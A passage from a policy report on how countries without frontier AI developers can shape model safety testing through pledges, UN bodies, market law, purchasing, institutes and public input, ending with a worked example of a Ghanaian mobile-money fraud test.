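| Paris Call | Shared methods and published results | Nobody; signatories make political promises | A signed text |
| Market-access law | Which tests a model needs | Any developer that sells there | Compulsory tests in the EU and China |
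| Purchasing rules | Evidence that a seller must provide | Sellers that want the contract | Guidelines in preparation |
| Public institutes | Any step, if they have access to models | Depends on agreements or law | Kenya's fraud tasks, among others |
| Public input | Hazards and test questions | Nobody, unless the organiser agrees | About 3,200 biased answers from Singapore's challenge |

### Pledges by developers

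In February 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at a summit in New Delhi. Four Indian firms also signed, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) notes that the two commitments are voluntary. Under the first, companies will help produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes this evidence as a basis for policy. The second commitment concerns tests for under-represented languages and cultural settings.

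*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the language commitment a first of its kind but warns that it could become a box-checking exercise. The paper cites a Microsoft Research survey that found many languages with millions of users appear in only one benchmark. A company could add such a language to its list by running a single translated test.

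The language commitment has had little visible effect on safety tests so far, though companies may be developing tests they haven't published. Anthropic, one of the signatories, tested harmful requests in seven languages for its April 2026 model and in seven again for Fable 5.1. The usage commitment could help testers, who could turn incident counts into rates if they knew how many people use a model in each country. But the companies promised those figures for economic research, so someone would have to ask them to share the figures for safety work too.

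A larger group formed in September 2026. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists 60 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Senegal's telecommunications ministry and the African language group Masakhane. The signatories want an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to be able to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. They plan to build open language data, measure progress with benchmarks, develop working tools, and protect users' privacy and consent.

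ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026) reports that a secretariat will track what each signatory promised, but the coalition's members are still deciding how to govern it. In the article, an Anthropic executive admitted that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular".

Better language skills could make some models more dangerous, as Canada's annotators warned about agents working in Farsi. If the partnership measures only how useful a model is in Hausa, it could miss a growing risk as scores rise. It could use the same translators and recordings for safety tests, and publish a score for how each model handles harmful requests beside each skill score. African and Asian members could still ask for this before the rules are settled.

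### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies on AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 people who serve as individuals, with no more than two from any country. It assesses evidence but doesn't prescribe policy. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments and other groups. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and the Dialogue held its first meeting that month in Geneva. Its next meeting is in New York in May 2027, according to Jahangir and Hendrix.

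Testing starts with choosing which hazards to look for, and the panel could influence that choice. Its example of machines that translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides" gave testers a specific harm to check for. Developers don't have to act on such findings, and none has publicly credited the panel with a change to its release tests.

In November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested they could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026) adds that he wanted comparable evaluations, common terms and for each country to be better able to test whether AI systems work safely in local conditions.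 Local testing would do the most to give more countries a say in how tests are designed. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica noted, so his successor will have to see the plan through.

A universal framework could easily take years or end up vague. Governments disagree about whether AI needs binding rules, and some would use a UN list of harms to promote censorship. UN member states could still agree on a common form for proposing tests and a common way to publish the results, even if they don't agree on every harm. The form would cover the threat model, evidence, tasks and scoring rules. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, argues that the roadmap for dealing with AI risks already exists. If so, getting developers to follow it is the harder task.

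### The Paris Call

French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Canadian prime minister's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and invites others to join. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, also lists Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, the only low-income country among the nine.

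The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to hacking, weapons and loss of control. They also agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a public collection that could include testing tools and red-teaming instructions. The collection could save a new institute months of work, though the institute would again start from hazards that others had chosen.

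Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call is too weak. It sets no shared risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Developers agree to support independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A developer that gives early access to British testers but not to Sierra Leonean ones could therefore continue to do so.

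Another clause of the Call may give smaller states more leverage. Signatories commit to comply with rigorous safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. If Sierra Leone adopted a standard for fraud tests, its government could cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's public commitment in negotiations with them, though it couldn't take them to court over the Call itself.

### Selling into a market

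China already makes its compulsory test a condition of offering AI services to the public. The European Union's AI Act applies a similar principle to the risks of frontier models. It covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test such a model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025.

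Developers can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act applies to it anyway, which is the main advantage of a law over a pledge. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

The EU can demand safety tests largely because developers don't want to lose access to its market. It has about 450 million people and annual output of roughly $20 trillion, while Kenya's output is $130 billion, less than 1% of that. If Kenya alone demanded an expensive test, a developer might launch there late or not at all. Google launched late even in the EU, where its chatbot Bard arrived in 2023, months after its American launch.

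A single state can sometimes get a developer to change its product. In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored service about four weeks later, with clearer privacy information and an age check. But Italy was enforcing EU data-protection law, so other European regulators could have followed. India and Brazil may have enough users to act alone. Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* ranks them second and third in the world for visits to ChatGPT, with 16% and 5.8% of the total.

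Smaller states would probably have more influence through a regional bloc than alone. ASEAN has more people than the EU, and the African Union has 55 member states, but neither has a regulator with the European Commission's powers, and ASEAN's AI guidance is voluntary. Members could begin by assessing models jointly while each government still makes its own decision. Medicine regulators in southern Africa have worked this way since 2013 through Zazibona, jointly reviewing applications for new drugs before each country decides whether to register them. An equivalent for AI would give a developer one set of tests to pass instead of one for each country.

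Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Africa and Latin America and lists fear of diplomatic backlash among the obstacles to testing there. Governments may also fear that strict rules will leave their citizens with older models. They could reduce both risks by asking developers for information first. If a developer only has to publish its safety scores in the country's main languages, it will spend far less than it would to meet a licence requirement, so it has less reason to leave. Market rules can't keep out an open model that people can download from abroad, but they can cover local companies that build services on it.

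The EU's rules also give priority to the EU's own market. Other countries gain from European tests for weapons and hacking risks, but a harm confined to Ghana would need a Ghanaian or African rule.

### Purchasing

A government that can't regulate a developer may still be its customer. A health ministry could write into a contract that an AI medical adviser must pass a test in Swahili, with questions and a pass mark set by Kenyan clinicians. This would not require a new law, but it would bind only the seller, which could decline the contract.

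At the launch of the Global South AI Safety Research Network in New Delhi in February 2026, Urvashi Aneja of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab said purchasing gives countries in the global South important leverage. Another speaker, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant, complained that "there is no penalty of not being safe", according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Losing a contract would be such a penalty. The network plans to write purchasing guidelines but has not reported any contract that uses them.

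Many public bodies buy too little to influence a frontier developer. They could buy together, or work through a donor such as the Gates Foundation, which could require a local test for every AI tool it pays for. Working through a donor would move power from the developer to the foundation unless the countries' own ministries wrote the tests.

Contracts also tend to be signed after a model's general release, when the tests for that version are finished. A buyer can still require new tests before each update. If the seller runs one model for all its customers, a failed test in Kenya might delay the update in other countries too, or the seller might keep only Kenya on the old version.

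### Institutes, money and access

A regulator or buyer needs someone who can run the tests. The best recent review of how well governments can check models comes from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Two of the review's three leaders work at Chinese institutions and the third at the University of Cambridge. The other named writers work at Chinese institutions or for the Conference. People from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, which build models, also contributed.

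The team scored 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had laws and responsible agencies, but fewer were ready to test anything:

- nearly half had fairly stable arrangements for safety research;
- fewer than 40%, or nine countries at most, had them for red-teaming and tests of whole systems;
- about a fifth had them for reducing risks and controlling deployment;
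- about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses.

High-income countries scored better overall, and they made up 13 of the 24 countries. Only three were lower-middle- or low-income, although more than 70 economies fall into those two groups, so the global picture is probably worse than the averages suggest. The scores also reflect published arrangements, and a country can publish a red-teaming plan without having a capable team.

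Many states are unlikely to have their own institute soon, as Aneja said at the New Delhi event. She was there to launch the Global South AI Safety Research Network, also called the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance and ITS Rio in Brazil. They announced five projects for the first year: multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, the purchasing guidelines, better evaluation methods, and tests of AI for health workers.

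The network could bring in hazards and questions from places that government institutes don't reach, but it has no official authority over a model's release. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras worried that several such networks were starting at once, in Africa, in China and through the UN. Each will need money and staff, and the same few specialists may sit on all of them. The networks could avoid some of this by dividing the work, with one handling health tests and another fraud.

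Regional institutes would spread the cost further. The EU already takes part in NAAIMES as a single member, and an African or Caribbean institute could do the same. A developer might also find it easier to trust one secure laboratory than twenty. But larger countries could dominate a regional institute. Nigeria and South Africa could end up choosing which hazards to test for on Malawi's behalf, much as Britain and Singapore have done for Kenya. The members could prevent this by reserving part of every test for proposals from smaller states.

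Lack of computing power is the obstacle officials mention most. Dias cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the world's clusters of AI chips and China 15%. At the November summit in Bridgetown, participants proposed shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua. A pool would help an institute test open models, which it has to run itself, but would help much less with closed models, which run on the developer's machines. To test closed models, institutes mainly need permission, early access and money for usage fees, which Dias says can reach thousands of dollars.

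Funding also has to outlast a single model. A team that spends its first year writing tasks and training markers produces most of its value in the second and third years, when it can repeat the test on new models. A one-year grant or a batch of expiring credits covers the expensive setup but runs out before the team can reuse the test.

In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that such spending supports development as well as safety. They cite a 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica's government, which they say cost about 2.4% of a year's output. They base their proposal for sharing expertise on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which builds safety standards into its help with nuclear technology. The comparison suits training and equipment better than model access, because the agency's inspectors have treaty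 rights to enter nuclear sites, while no treaty gives an AI institute the right to examine a model.

Guaranteed access would need a written agreement covering how many weeks before release an institute gets access, whether it can test with the safety filters off, how many requests it can send, whether it may publish without the developer's approval, and what happens if it finds a serious problem. Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks, particularly of models with strong hacking skills. They could let an approved institute work through a monitored connection, so that the model never leaves their servers.

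### Asking the public

Officials and experts can miss harms that other people live with, especially when the state is responsible for them. In a citizen panel, organisers pick residents by lot, let them question specialists and ask them to agree on recommendations. Such a panel could rank the harms for a local test or decide how serious a loss must be to count. In community-written tests, the people affected also help with the questions. For an Indian health test called Samiksha, Microsoft and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project worked with community health workers, who explained which words patients use and how long an answer should be.

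Singapore's red-teaming challenge drew attention to caste and regional prejudice, but no developer has reported using its findings in a later release test.

Public input has changed a model at least once. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a small model on the result. That model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on language and mathematics. Everyone consulted lived in a country that develops frontier models, and the experiment affected training rather than a release decision. But it shows that a developer can train a model on public preferences and measure the effect.

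People who have never heard of a particular pathogen can't easily judge how much testing it needs, and a panel may put familiar harms first. Organisers could leave the core tests for weapons and loss of control to specialists and ask the panel to choose the local tests.

A more common failure is to consult outside groups without giving them any influence. Bhatia and colleagues report that companies ask these groups for help only sporadically and often don't tell them what came of it. A developer could commit beforehand to answer every proposal in writing, saying whether it will add the test and, if not, why. It could still refuse every proposal, but the refusals would be on the public record, and a regulator could ask about them.

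### Cost, secrecy and comparable results

Local tests take a lot of labour even before anyone runs a model. Dias describes how researchers adapted the American Bias Benchmark for Question Answering to India. They checked the templates by hand and changed or added to them, had annotators confirm that each made sense locally, translated them into seven languages, checked the translations and developed new measures. A small country can't do all this for every hazard, but it could start with one or two harms for which its police, hospitals or banks already keep good records.

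Secrecy is a bigger barrier than money in weapons-related tests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that two sets of American export rules, one for military items and one for goods with both civilian and military uses, can restrict who sees the test questions. The rules cover technical information as well as equipment, and showing controlled information to a foreign national can count as an export even within the United States. A Kenyan biologist might therefore need a licence to read a question that an American colleague could read without one.

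Secrecy is justified when a test question contains part of a recipe, but testing safeguards often doesn't require such questions. A Swahili speaker can write a request for help with a dangerous pathogen without knowing how to grow it. If the model answers, a trusted person can translate the answer and a cleared specialist can judge how dangerous it is. Testers from non-frontier states could then choose the language, wording and pretext without access to the sensitive knowledge, though they would still have to trust the specialist's verdict. The Forum considers national institutes natural partners for this work because they can recruit native speakers and provide secure facilities.

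Fraud is a good place to begin because fraud tests have few of these restrictions. The World Internet Conference also lists fraud-related misuse as one of the areas where countries could cooperate first.

A small set of shared tasks could keep national results comparable. Suppose Ghana and Indonesia each write 80 fraud tasks and both run the same 20 shared tasks. A model fails 10% of the shared tasks in both countries, but 15% of Ghana's own tasks and 30% of Indonesia's. The matching scores on the shared tasks suggest that the two teams grade alike and that the model is about equally safe in both languages. The difference between the countries' own tasks then probably comes from the frauds they cover. Twenty tasks give only a rough check, so a high-stakes comparison would need more.

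### How a fraud test from Ghana could affect a release

Ghana might want frontier developers to test for mobile-money fraud, but it has no frontier developer and doesn't belong to NAAIMES. The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps follow from how testing works now.

1. **Evidence.** Police, the central bank and mobile-money companies collect recent cases. They identify where a model could help a criminal, such as by writing convincing messages in Twi, a widely spoken Ghanaian language, or by planning a chain of transfers.
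2. **Tasks.** Investigators write 100 harmful requests and 100 similar but innocent ones, each in Twi and English. The innocent requests show whether a model simply refuses to discuss mobile money.
3. **Adoption.** An institute with access to unreleased models, or a new regional one, agrees to include the test. Ghana keeps control of the harm definition and the scoring rules.
4. **Access.** The developer lets the institute test the model several weeks before release, with the same safeguards that customers will get.
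5. **Marking.** The institute sends every request three times, which produces 1,200 answers. At five minutes each, marking takes 100 hours. Two Ghanaians who each mark everything need about two and a half weeks.
6. **A limit.** The developer and Ghana agree beforehand that the model may help with no more than 5% of the harmful requests in either language.
7. **A consequence.** If the model exceeds the limit, the developer has to fix it and repeat the test before release.

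Suppose the model gives useful help at least once with eight of the 100 harmful requests in Twi. The measured rate is 8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 15%, so the true rate could be below the 5% limit. The agreement has to specify how to handle such a result. Ghana might treat any measured rate above 5% as a failure, while the developer might want to test more requests before delaying a launch worth millions of dollars.

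The last step is the hardest to secure. Neither OpenAI's release rules nor California's law would cover ordinary mobile-money fraud, and the European code could require developers to consider it only if similar frauds had a large effect in Europe. Otherwise, Ghana would need its own rule or contract. For example, a group of West African central banks could bar the mobile-money companies they supervise from using any model that fails the test.

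Such a rule would directly affect only sales in West Africa. The developer could sell the model elsewhere on schedule and repair the Twi safeguards later. A global delay would become more likely if larger markets adopted the test, or if the developer found it cheaper to fix one model before launch than to maintain two versions. Ghana could carry out the first two steps with its own staff. After that it would depend on an institute, a developer and a group of regulators, none of which currently has a duty to help.
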